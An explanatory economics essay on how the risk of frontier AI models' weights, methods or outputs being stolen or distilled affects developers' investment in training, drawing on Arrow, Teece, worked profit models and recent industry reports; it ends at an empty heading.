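# Expected theft and the incentive to invest in training frontier AI models

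## What can be copied from an AI developer, and why investors might care

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models that exist when its developer builds it. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other companies spend billions of dollars a year making such models. Each finished model is a set of computer files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. Whether that prospect discourages the spending depends on expected theft, which is the chance that someone steals the work multiplied by the profit the developer would lose, as the developer and its investors estimate both before they commit the money. If they put the chance at one in ten, say, and the lost profit at $5 billion, expected theft lowers the project's value to them by $500 million. They may still go ahead, though perhaps with a smaller training run or stronger security.

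### How developers make and sell a frontier model

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, uses the term for all the parameters a model derives from its training data. Anyone with the weight file and suitable computers can run the model.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights until it predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the weights further by rewarding good answers. Jared Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

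The run that produces a released model is the last step of a longer and more expensive search. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, machine-generated training data and other research. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public, and Denain and Wu put the share spent on final runs at about 23% and 12%, respectively. These estimates are highly uncertain, but all three companies spent most of the money finding out what works.

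Most frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Some customers type into an app such as ChatGPT. Others are companies whose software sends requests automatically, and they pay according to use. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists five sources of revenue: consumer apps, model access, business and government contracts, licensing fees, and indirect earnings through cloud services and advertising.

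Running a trained model to answer requests, which is called inference, uses computing power every time, whereas a film or an ordinary computer program costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated from press reports that Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on inference, or 60 cents for each dollar of revenue. Computing power for research and development cost another $4.1 billion.

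*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Most of the computing spending still goes to research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, of which less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers.

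A thief therefore avoids the cost of research and training but still has to pay for inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, so stealing a two-year-old model saves much less than stealing it when it was new.

### Four ways a rival can gain from the work

"Copying" here means stealing a model's weights, stealing the methods used to produce them, or training another model on its answers without permission (unauthorised distillation). Rivals can also download weights that a developer has chosen to publish. This requires no theft, but rivals who use those weights compete for the same profits.

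**Stealing weights.** RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because they condense its investment in data, algorithms and computing power into one object. According to a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a thief who has the weights can run the model at once and adapt it to new purposes without doing its own research. The weights may also reveal some of the techniques used to create them. But stealing them does not give the thief the computing capacity to serve millions of users, or the developer's next model.

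A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy. Unlike a manufacturer that loses a lorryload of phones, it can serve as many customers as before, and it may not know that anything has happened. It suffers a loss only if the thief, or someone the thief supplies, wins customers from it or forces its prices down. The damage to include in any estimate of expected theft therefore depends on what the thief can do with the weights, and hardly at all on what they cost to produce.

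**Stealing methods.** Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include model architectures, ways of cleaning data, and ways of serving answers more efficiently. The term excludes raw datasets, though a stolen dataset would also help a rival train its own model.

Methods are harder to guard than weights because they are in code, in internal documents and in the heads of staff, and some of the most valuable are short enough to explain in a conversation. Experts at a workshop that RAND held for the study thought that a major idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. To use a stolen method, a thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them. But the method can improve every later model the thief trains, so Brass-Gershovich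 and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single set of weights. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to make a model more useful. Someone who had stolen it before publication could have improved any language model they were able to train.

The OpenAI figures for 2024 give a rough upper limit on the saving. A rival that knew everything the company had learned that year could have skipped up to $4.5 billion of exploration, but would still have had to pay for the final runs. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of such a saving. They reasoned that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and should therefore put a larger share of their research computing into final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai does not, and with three companies in the sample, they call the evidence inconclusive.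 Lawful learning would also produce the predicted pattern, since ideas spread through publications and rumour as well.

The law protects much of this know-how only as a trade secret, which is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer that publishes its recipe, or fails to take those steps, loses the protection.

**Distilling from outputs.** Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also distill a developer's model by sending it many chosen questions and training on the replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says this can give a rival powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently.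 Anthropic has an interest in making the practice look serious, but it also has the records, which it says show that three Chinese developers collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The distiller imitates some of the original model's abilities without access to its weights, and must supply its own model to train and the chips to train it on. The developer keeps its weights and methods, and may even collect a fee for the requests. People disagree about whether distillation without permission counts as theft. The developer sells the same answers that the distiller trains on, so it cannot prevent distillation entirely without ending its sales.

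**Downloading published weights.** Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download. The downloader gets the same weights a thief would, subject to a licence, and has no need to hide. The developer keeps its copy but gives up exclusive use of the model.

Open models limit how much a theft can cost a developer. Epoch AI found that open models small enough for a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year, and inferred that a company would struggle to hold a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. If that is right, stolen weights will soon compete with free models. The profit at risk then falls mostly within the developer's lead time, when it sells something rivals cannot yet match. A theft could be expensive in the first month of that period but might cost very little by the eleventh.

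### Arrow's problem

The classic economic account of copying is Kenneth Arrow's. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) treats invention as the production of information and asks whether a market would produce enough of it. Information costs a lot to discover and very little to pass on. Without legal protection, an inventor who sells it to one buyer creates a competitor, because the buyer can reproduce it "at little or no cost". Even making the first sale is difficult, because buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

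In a made-up example based on Arrow's model of a cost-saving invention, many competing firms make a product for $10 a unit and together sell a million units at that price. An inventor finds a way to make it for $8 and can charge the firms a royalty of up to $2 a unit, the amount they save. Royalties at that rate total $2 million, so research that costs $1.5 million is worth doing.

Arrow assumed in this calculation that the inventor could collect the royalty. If the firms instead learn the method for free and can expand output as they like, they undercut one another until the price reaches $8 and the royalty falls to zero. An inventor who foresees this does not spend the $1.5 million, even though society would have saved more than that.

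Later economists use "appropriability" for the degree to which an innovator can keep the profit from its innovation. Arrow thought patents and similar rights could raise it only to a limited extent, because staff take knowledge with them when they change employers and any productive use of information reveals part of it. He expected private firms to invest less in research than would be ideal for society, with the largest shortfall in basic research, and concluded that governments or other bodies not driven by profit would have to fund some research.

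Arrow saw one way for an owner to keep a monopoly on information without help from the law, which was to use it and sell it to nobody. He doubted this would be worth much, since the owner might be worse than others at exploiting the discovery. Frontier developers have nonetheless built their business this way, selling their models' answers and keeping the weights. Distillation closely matches Arrow's remark that using information gives it away.

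Arrow's argument is a limited guide to AI investment. He compared what firms spend with what would be best for society, and argued that they spend too little because of copying, but also because research is risky and the same information can serve any amount of production. Even very large spending may be less than the ideal, so it is consistent with his argument. He did not estimate how much a given risk of copying reduces a firm's budget. In his argument, copiers can also expand at will, whereas someone who copies a frontier model has to obtain the chips to run it.

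### The puzzle about investors

*Hot Take*, a post by Peter Jordan on the Effective Altruism Forum, used this reasoning to pose a puzzle. Jordan argued that if anyone could easily steal any model, training one would bring no profit, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. The incentive to invest would be huge if nobody could steal a model, because the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work) could dominate its rivals. Jordan placed the real world between these extremes, and thought that governments could almost certainly steal from any of the three leading developers and that criminals and rival companies perhaps could. Investors should therefore expect an AGI to be stolen as soon as they had paid for it, and should not fund one. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the declared aim of building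 one.

The sums are now much larger. Anthropic had committed at least $542 billion to future computing and infrastructure, according to its share prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

The large sums invested show that expected theft has not stopped investment, but they don't show whether investors would have paid still more for a model that nobody could steal. The claim in Jordan's argument that most needs support is that theft wipes out nearly all the return. A foreign government that copies a model for its own use may never take a customer from the company that made it. A rival may lack the chips to serve the copy, or the law may keep it out of the markets where most of the revenue is. The developer may have a better model on sale by the time the stolen one is running. Investors may also have misjudged the danger, in which case their money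 is poor evidence that the danger is small. Jordan found it equally mysterious that anyone pays to build models and then gives the weights away. Part of the answer may be that some owners earn their return elsewhere, for instance from cloud services. Such owners also have less to fear from theft.

### Evidence that could settle it

No one has compared two identical AI developers, one of them safe from theft, to measure directly how the risk of theft affects investment. Economic theory can show when that risk should shrink a training run and when it should leave the best size unchanged, but it can't supply the probabilities. Surveys record what research managers believe protects their profits, such as secrecy or speed, but most of those managers work in older industries. Natural experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. When a change in the law strengthens trade secret protection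 in some places but not others, economists can compare what firms then spend on research, though few of those firms make anything like a frontier model.

Case histories of companies whose secrets were stolen show the damage over years, but they are the easiest evidence to misread, because a company can lose a secret and then decline for some other reason. The conduct of AI developers is more direct evidence. Several have found rivals copying them, and their budgets afterwards are partly public. Court cases and statutes help show whether a copier can sell to the developer's customers. The cost of strong security is also relevant, because a developer that expected ruinous theft should be willing to pay a great deal to prevent it.

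Share prices and insurance premiums can help estimate losses from theft. An event study, which estimates the effect of news on a firm's value from unusual movements in its share price, can show how much shareholders think a theft has cost. The premium for insurance against stolen weights would be a closer measure of expected theft in dollars, because insurers base premiums on the chance of a loss and the size of the payout. Arrow gave a reason to expect such insurance to be scarce. Fire insurance weakens the owner's motive to prevent fires, and a developer fully insured against theft would likewise have less reason to guard its weights.

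## Theory: how the risk of theft changes the return on a training run

The risk of theft lowers the return on a training run by an amount that depends on how likely the theft is, when it happens, and how much business the thief can take. A simple economic model with illustrative figures shows how these factors combine.

### The expected return on one run

Suppose that a run costs K and that the finished model earns m a month, after inference costs, for the L months in which it stays competitive. With probability p, somebody steals the weights at month t and takes a share s of the monthly profit from then on. The share s also covers any profit the developer gives up by cutting prices to keep its customers. Then:

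expected profit = m × [L − p × s × (L − t)] − K

Suppose a training run costs $2 billion and earns $0.5 billion a month for 12 months, and that any theft happens at the end of month 3. Without theft, the developer makes a profit of $4 billion. If the chance of theft (p) is 0.5 and the thief would take a tenth of the remaining earnings (s = 0.1), the expected profit is $3.78 billion. If the thief would take four fifths, it is $2.2 billion. Expected profit reaches zero only when p × s is about 0.89, which requires near-certain theft by someone who then takes about nine tenths of the remaining earnings.

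Only the product of p and s matters, so a certain theft that takes 5% of later profit has the same expected cost as a one-in-ten chance of losing half of it. This weakens the puzzle about investors that Peter Jordan raises in *Hot Take*. Even if theft is certain and immediate (p = 1 and t = 0), the $2 billion run loses money only if the thieves take more than two thirds of the profit, and a thief without enough chips or customers may take very little.

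Any value of p is a judgement, because nobody can work it out from past cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts may also have gone unnoticed or unreported.

### Smaller runs that still pay

A developer also has to decide how large a run to make. Larger runs produce better models, but each extra dollar usually adds less than the one before. Suppose that monthly profit is a × K^b, where a is a constant and b lies between 0 and 1. If b is 0.5, the developer must spend four times as much to double its monthly profit. The risk of theft multiplies the expected income from every dollar by

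f = 1 − p × s × (L − t)/L

so expected profit becomes a × K^b × L × f − K. This is highest where one more dollar of spending brings in exactly one more dollar of income, that is, where a × b × L × f × K^(b−1) = 1. Solving for K shows that the risk of theft multiplies the best size of run by f^(1/(1−b)).

The table continues the example with b = 0.5 and the value of a at which a $2 billion run still earns $0.5 billion a month.

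| p × s | Expected profit on a $2bn run | Most profitable size of run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.0bn | $4.5bn |
| 0.05 | $3.78bn | $4.17bn |
| 0.4 | $2.2bn | $2.2bn |
| 0.89 | about zero | $0.5bn |

When the risk of theft is 0.05, the developer spends about 7% less than it would without the risk, and when it is 0.4, the developer spends about half as much. A developer that ignored a risk of 0.4 and did the $4.5 billion run anyway would still expect to make $1.8 billion, so the profitability of frontier runs is poor evidence that theft has no effect on their size. At 0.89, the risk wipes out the return on a $2 billion run, but a $0.5 billion run would still be worth doing.

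These results are sensitive to b. If b is 0.8, so that profit rises almost in proportion to spending, the same two risks cut the size of the best run by 17% and 83%. If b is 0.2, they cut it by 5% and 36%. The value of b depends on what customers would pay for a model better than any now on sale, which developers probably know only roughly.

The best size for a run shrinks because the expected loss grows with the amount spent. If a theft would instead cost a fixed amount, such as $300 million for investigations and replacement equipment, an extra dollar of training would earn as much as before. The best size would then stay the same, unless the loss were big enough to make the whole project unprofitable. A better model may also attract more capable thieves. In that case p rises with K, and the developer has a further reason to spend less.

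### How quickly models lose value without theft

The example assumes that profit is steady for a year and then stops. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked each model version's actual weekly revenue from 2024 to 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company. A frontier version lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

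If profit falls in line with that share, about 45% of a model's lifetime profit is still to come at month 3, compared with 75% in the example. A theft at that point therefore puts less profit at risk. With p × s at 0.4 and b at 0.5, the best run shrinks by about a third instead of a half.

That probably understates the harm from theft, because the whole market was growing. OpenRouter's paid revenue rose about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less in dollars than at the start. Large AI companies' total revenue grew more slowly, and Zhang and colleagues calculated that a version's revenue would fall by 67% to 78% if the market grew at those companies' rate. About 60% of the year's profit would then still be unearned at month 3, and the best run would shrink by a little over 40%. OpenRouter's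 customers can also switch models by changing a line of text, whereas large companies with their own contracts probably switch more slowly.

A training programme also leaves the developer with data, methods and infrastructure for its next models. Zhang and colleagues estimated that this inherited capability loses roughly 40% to 50% of its value a year. After three months, well over four fifths of its value is still to come. For the same p and s, stealing methods therefore threatens more future profit than stealing weights, which supports RAND's view that some insights are worth more than any single set of weights.

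The same distinction helps explain why developers keep paying for models that go out of date so fast. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, at a 60% margin, a version recovers its development cost only if its annualised revenue about a month after launch is 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost. They argued that investment continues because developers get several versions from one pretrained base and carry what they learn into later ones. On that view, K, m and L are better read as describing a series of models, and a theft of one model's weights affects only part of the series.

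### When copying leads to more spending

The analysis so far assumes that the developer does nothing after the theft, but it could bring forward its next model. Suppose that in the original example someone does steal the weights at month 3 and takes 80% of the profit. The developer can spend another $2 billion on a replacement that is ready at month 6 and earns the full $0.5 billion a month for the rest of the year. The replacement recovers $2.4 billion of lost profit, which is more than it cost. The theft therefore cuts the year's profit from $4 billion to $0.8 billion but doubles spending on training, because without it the developer would have had no reason to build a replacement that earned no more than the old model.

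Training a replacement is profitable only if the replacement stays exclusive for long enough. If a thief also takes the replacement after three months, it recovers only $1.2 billion, less than the $2 billion it costs, and the developer does better to keep selling the model that was already stolen.

Economists call a firm's incentive to innovate in order to pull ahead of a close rival the escape-competition effect. In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) modelled industries with two firms, in which the one behind must catch up before it can take the lead. A firm's research in this model depends on how much more profit it would earn by innovating than by not innovating. A leader gains little from a further step because it already earns a high profit. When a rival copies the leader and draws level, the former leader's profit falls,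 and both firms then have a lot to gain from pulling ahead. Aghion and colleagues found that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth, because it leaves more industries with two evenly matched firms. The exceptions were industries where competition was already close to its maximum. As imitation becomes ever easier, growth always falls towards zero, because no lead lasts long enough to recover the cost of the research.

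Some evidence supports a turning point of this kind. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to roughly the level of the median industry and then fell. The pattern remained when, to separate cause from effect, they used privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority, which changed competition for reasons that had little to do with innovation. Griffith and Van Reenen later reviewed the research that grew out of this inverted-U finding in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*.

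The evidence from British firms applies only loosely to AI theft, because those firms faced more competition rather than having their work copied. When Aghion, Bloom and colleagues measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, which is the closest measure to a training budget, they found the same shape in a smaller sample, but it was not statistically significant. Their theory also predicts that competition spurs firms that are level with each other and discourages firms that are far behind. If this applies to AI, copying would push the few leading developers to spend more and give those far behind less reason to try to catch up.

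Leaks can help developers as well as hurt them. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, examined 6.8 million solutions to problems in nine fields, including 385 AI tasks, and modeled how new records arrive. If every attempt starts from scratch, the number of records grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts. If some attempts build on the best existing solution, it grows like the number of attempts divided by its logarithm. After 1,000 attempts, those formulas give about 7 and about 145, ignoring constants. Access to the best current work therefore matters a great deal in this model, though Yin and Wang counted records, not what anyone spent to set them.

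In the worked model, anything a developer learns from its rivals raises its profit from a given run. A gain of 4% cancels the effect of theft on the size of the run when p × s is 0.05, but the developer would need a gain of 43% when p × s is 0.4. These gains help only a developer that keeps spending, though, and a developer that expects to pick up its rivals' results cheaply may prefer to wait for them.

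The risk of theft can also raise spending by giving developers a reason to invest in security. Each unit of reduction in p is worth m × s × (L − t). If the thief would take 80% of the profit, cutting the chance of theft from 0.5 to 0.1 is worth $1.44 billion on the $2 billion run. If the thief would take 10%, the same improvement is worth only $180 million. At an 80% share and a 0.5 chance of theft, security that only delayed the theft until month 9 would be worth $1.2 billion. A developer might therefore cut its training budget and still spend more on training and security combined. Because its value rises with m, security is easier to justify for a large and profitable model than for a small one.

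### Would better security speed up the race?

If the risk of theft discourages investment, preventing theft should increase it. Jordan argued in *Hot Take* that each improvement in security makes investing and racing more attractive, because fewer people can steal the result and compete for the profit. The premise that exclusive control encourages investment is common. For example, Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes full control over a closed model as a strong incentive for its provider to invest heavily.

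Better security could affect racing more than profit, because developers hurry in response to the gap between the winner's and loser's profits. Suppose two developers compete for $10 billion of profit and the loser gets nothing unless it steals the model. If p × s is 0.4 and the loser is the thief, the winner expects to keep $6 billion and the loser expects $4 billion, a gap of $2 billion. Perfect security would widen the gap to $10 billion. If the thief is an outsider, the loser still gets nothing, so the gap is already $6 billion without better security. Jordan's argument is therefore much stronger for security that stops rival developers than for security that stops a foreign government with no commercial ambitions.

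Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a more detailed model of such a race. Gan varied how much a head start is worth, which theft by a rival would reduce, but did not study theft itself. Three developers choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each wants to win a commercial prize but knows that moving faster raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three companies. In the main case they devote 50% to this research and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a head start counts for half as much, they devote 8% and take 29 months. If it counts for nothing, they devote 0.33% and take 55 months.

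The effect has the same direction as in Jordan, but the numbers are not forecasts. Gan assumed the 50% share and then chose the value of a head start that would produce it. The developers' payoffs also leave out what customers pay along the way. The slowdown depends on the assumption that delay makes AI safer. In a version of the model where safety knowledge does not build up over time, Gan's developers do not slow down at all, even under a common rule.

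There are good replies to Jordan's argument. It depends on thieves being able to take a large part of the business. In the worked model, perfect security enlarges the best run by about 8% if p × s is only 0.05, but doubles it if p × s is 0.4. Investment has also grown very large under existing security, so better protection has less room to increase it. The escape-competition effect may reverse the conclusion, because a developer whose rival has just drawn level with a stolen model has a strong reason to rush out the next one. Security also uses money that could have gone into training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, closing the present gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings. Jordan left out the danger of criminals misusing stolen models, and said that anyone mainly worried about misuse would find the case for security much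 stronger.

### Gold's proposal to slow the field with open weights

Jake Gold, a software engineer, has proposed using the same logic deliberately. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for governments to make frontier companies accept outside evaluators, as part of an effort to slow the field down. Gold (2026) replied the same day, in *An open letter to Dario*, that it would work better to require any model offered to the public to be open-weight. Anthropic would have to publish the weights of its Fable model on the day of release, and OpenAI those of Astra. Models used only internally or for research would be exempt.

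Gold's main argument is that rules on evaluators or computing power would protect the leading companies' profits without slowing them down. Those companies would help to write the rules, because nobody else understands the details well enough, and could pay for compliance more easily than newcomers. Gold thinks companies could not game or dodge a duty to publish weights.

The letter does not explain in economic terms why the law would slow anyone down. A possible reason, based on the worked model, is that compulsory publication is like a theft that is certain to happen on the first day. If copiers would take 80% of the profit, the $2 billion run loses $0.8 billion, and the most profitable run is 4% as large as it would be if the developer could keep its weights private. If they would take 10%, the most profitable run is 81% as large. The size of the effect of Gold's law would thus depend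 on how much business copiers could win with the free weights.

Aghion, Harris and colleagues give Gold some support, since very easy imitation stops growth altogether in their model. A weaker law that allowed developers to publish a few months after release could backfire, because it might bring rivals just close enough to make those developers hurry.

Gan's model is less favourable to Gold's law than it first seems. In the model, when developers publish all their findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, and they slow to the pace they would have chosen together, taking 69 months. But Gan notes that real releases come with a delay, which restores part of the head start, and that companies keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Gan also notes that published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. All three problems apply to Gold's law,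 which covers weights but not methods. A developer could keep its best model in-house for months, use it to build the next one, and publish only what it chose to sell. If it could earn enough by using the model itself, for instance to design drugs or write software for sale, it might never offer the model to the public.

Gold also assumes that openness discourages investment, but much of the industry says the opposite. In an open letter published by Microsoft (2026), supporters of open weights argue that letting many organisations build on advanced models creates competition, which spurs innovation and lowers costs. The signatories have commercial interests, but the escape-competition effect gives their claim some basis. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) also reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, had reached frontier-level performance, so someone was evidently willing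 to pay to train an open model of that quality.

That does not show that today's leaders would keep paying for training runs if the law forced them to publish. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer cares about its distance from its best rival. Opening a model brings the developer outside improvements, reputation and recruits, but also lets rivals build on it. In the model, developers at the back have the most reason to open because they add little to what the leaders already know, while a leader would give away much more. An open model from a challenger fits this pattern, so it is weak evidence about what the leader would do.

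The safety objection is that a published model cannot be recalled. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that open weights make gatekeeping impossible, so criminals can use the model as freely as anyone else. Gold's law might delay the next model while giving criminals the current one, and the letter does not address this. Amodei had raised the same worry before Gold wrote. Willison, who blogs about AI, reported that Amodei had warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks and had called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, but had also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

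## Theory: who earns the profit when the weights can be copied

In the worked model, the damage from a theft depends on s, the share of later profit that the thief takes. This share is small if the thief has few chips or customers. In 1986 the economist David Teece published a general account of who profits from an innovation that others can copy, and economists have since applied it to AI.

### Teece's framework

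*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, divides the framework into two parts. The first is how well the innovator controls the knowledge behind the innovation, through patents, secrecy or other means. The second is who controls the complementary assets, the other things a firm needs before customers will buy, such as factories, distribution, repair services, regulatory expertise or a trusted brand.

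If an innovation is hard to copy, the inventor can rent or hire whatever else it needs and still keep most of the profit. If it is easy to copy, the outcome depends on whether the other assets needed to make the product are scarce. Suppose customers will pay $10 for a product that costs $6 to make, and twenty firms know how to make it. If any of them can build a factory, they compete until the price is close to $6, and customers get most of the benefit. If only one firm has a factory and nobody can build another soon, that firm can charge nearly $10 and keep nearly $4 per sale, whether or not it invented the product. An inventor without a factory can't sell its knowledge to that firm, because the firm already has it.

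One of Teece's cases is the CT scanner. EMI, a British electronics and music company, invented it and began selling it in the United States in 1973. The machine was complicated, so hospitals needed training, support and repairs, which EMI was poorly placed to provide. General Electric already had an organisation that could provide them. Within about six years EMI had lost the lead, and it soon left the business.

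Complementary assets can also protect an inventor after its legal protection ends. Azoulay and colleagues point to synthetic insulin, a market that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after their formulation patents expired, because of their brands, distribution and related assets. A developer whose weights are copied is in Eli Lilly's position if it has better access to chips and customers than the copier, and in EMI's position if the copier has better access.

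### Six assets that do not come with the weights

Writing when GPT-4 was among the leading models, Azoulay and colleagues argued that neither intellectual property nor secrecy would keep new competitors out for long. Much AI research may be too abstract to patent, and the field moves faster than patent offices. Secrecy worked better at the time, partly because engineers learn to tune large models by doing it, but they take that skill with them when they change jobs.

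Their main evidence that secrecy fails is the leak of Llama, a model whose weights Meta gave only to people who applied for them. On 3 March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests, the weights appeared on the web forum 4chan. Within a month other groups had released versions that followed instructions better or ran on ordinary devices. Llama or its direct descendants were the base for 30% of the language models that startups and academic groups introduced by the end of that year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still won customers for their closed models. But Meta was not selling access to Llama, so the leak is a poor guide to what a company would lose if the weights of its main product leaked.

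Azoulay and colleagues expected six complementary assets to keep the industry concentrated even if knowledge spread. A thief with only the weights would lack all six, but some matter much more than others.

The most obvious is computing, meaning the chips, networks and software for training and adapting models. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Even if Meta published every model it made, it would still control the machines that train the next one. A thief needs far fewer chips to run a stolen model and can rent them, so a shortage of computing mostly limits how many customers the thief can serve.

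Serving a model means answering customers' requests reliably, which requires keeping the service running, coping with surges in demand and protecting customers' data. A cloud company that obtained the weights could already do most of this, but a criminal group could do almost none of it. Neither would get the developer's place in products people already use. For example, Google can build its model into the Chrome browser, and Meta can put its own into WhatsApp.

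Safety and governance procedures include testing, audits and the handling of complaints. A thief gets some of the safety training, because it is in the weights, but not the developer's record with regulators and customers. Lacking that record is a serious problem for the thief, because a bank or hospital can hardly audit a supplier that has to hide where its product came from. Azoulay and colleagues thought strict safety rules could strengthen the leading developers further, much as Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, increased concentration among suppliers of web services.

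Benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, are probably the least useful protection. Companies and universities publish many of them, and a buyer can test a stolen model as easily as a legitimate one. A developer's private tests help it improve its next model, but a thief may never try to build one.

Non-public training data also matters mainly for the next model. The stolen weights already contain much of what the model learned from the data, so a thief can sell the results without having the data itself.

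The last asset is data from users. When people correct or rate a model's answers, the developer can use that feedback to improve the model, which may attract more users. The developer's version then gets better while the stolen copy stays the same. Azoulay and colleagues thought it too early to say whether this effect would favour large developers.

A thief who wants to sell the current model therefore needs computing power, a way to serve customers, and those customers' trust. A large rival with its own data centres has nearly all of this but lacks the right to use the model. Azoulay and colleagues also warned that these assets can lose value. For instance, cheaper ways to train and adapt models make a huge stock of chips less necessary.

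### How far a thief could cut the price

Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that stolen weights become less valuable if developers improve their models by spending more on inference. A model often gives better answers when it works on each problem for longer, but whoever runs it, including a thief, has to pay for the extra computing every time.

Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining, so a hundredfold increase in inference matches about a 25-fold increase in pretraining. Suppose a developer has a model that cost $100 million to train and costs 10 cents a task to run, and expects to sell 100 million tasks. It can get a much better model by increasing either pretraining 25-fold or inference a hundredfold.

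| | 25 times the training | 100 times the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $2.5bn | $0.1bn |
| Running cost per task | $0.10 | $10 |
| Price at which the developer breaks even | $25.10 | $11 |
| Price at which a thief breaks even | $0.10 | $10 |

The example leaves out that a bigger model also costs more to run. A thief could undercut the price of the heavily trained model by more than 99%. With the other model, the thief could undercut the price by only 9% and would need 100 times as many chips to serve the same customers.

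Ord was describing a future in which pretraining stalls near the level of GPT-4 and most new computing power goes into answering requests. The essay also considers a future in which developers use the extra inference during training, for instance to generate better training examples for the next model. In that case the spending again improves the weights, and a thief who copies them gets the benefit.

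Both kinds of spending have grown. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that in October an average request from an AI agent, software that carries out a task in many steps, contained 86,200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. At the prices each group paid in early November, the agent's request would cost about 1 cent and the person's about a seventh of a cent, and an agent makes many requests to finish one task. But Anthropic still spent most of its computing budget for the first half of 2026 on research, so the work that goes into its weights is expensive.

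Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue in 2025. A thief with the same running costs could have undercut Anthropic's prices by at most roughly 40% without losing money.

But a thief's running costs may well be higher. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling a stolen model to the public, because it has too few chips and could not match OpenAI's economies of scale. The post is short and, Banerjee says, hastily written, but its argument counts directly against the idea that theft ruins the return on training.

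It shows that the thief may earn nothing. The developer can still lose profit. Suppose the developer charges $1 for a request that costs it 60 cents to answer, and the thief's cost is 75 cents. If the thief has plenty of chips, the developer has to cut its price to 75 cents to keep its customers. The thief then sells nothing, but the developer's margin falls from 40 cents to 15 cents, so s is more than 0.6. If the thief has only enough chips for 5% of the customers, the developer does better to keep its price and lose those customers, and s is about 0.05. A shortage of chips therefore protects the developer much more than a modest difference in running costs.

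Banerjee made an exception for a model that the developer has not yet released, because the thief could then sell something better than anything on the market. Banerjee expected the developer to respond by releasing its own best model and winning on cost, though corporate bureaucracy might slow it. The thief could also sell the weights to other governments, perhaps for $100 million or more. Banerjee doubted that the weights would sell for much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

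Some thieves might also publish the weights out of conviction. They would need no chips of their own, because companies that already had chips could run the model if they were willing to take the legal risk.

### What open-weight models show

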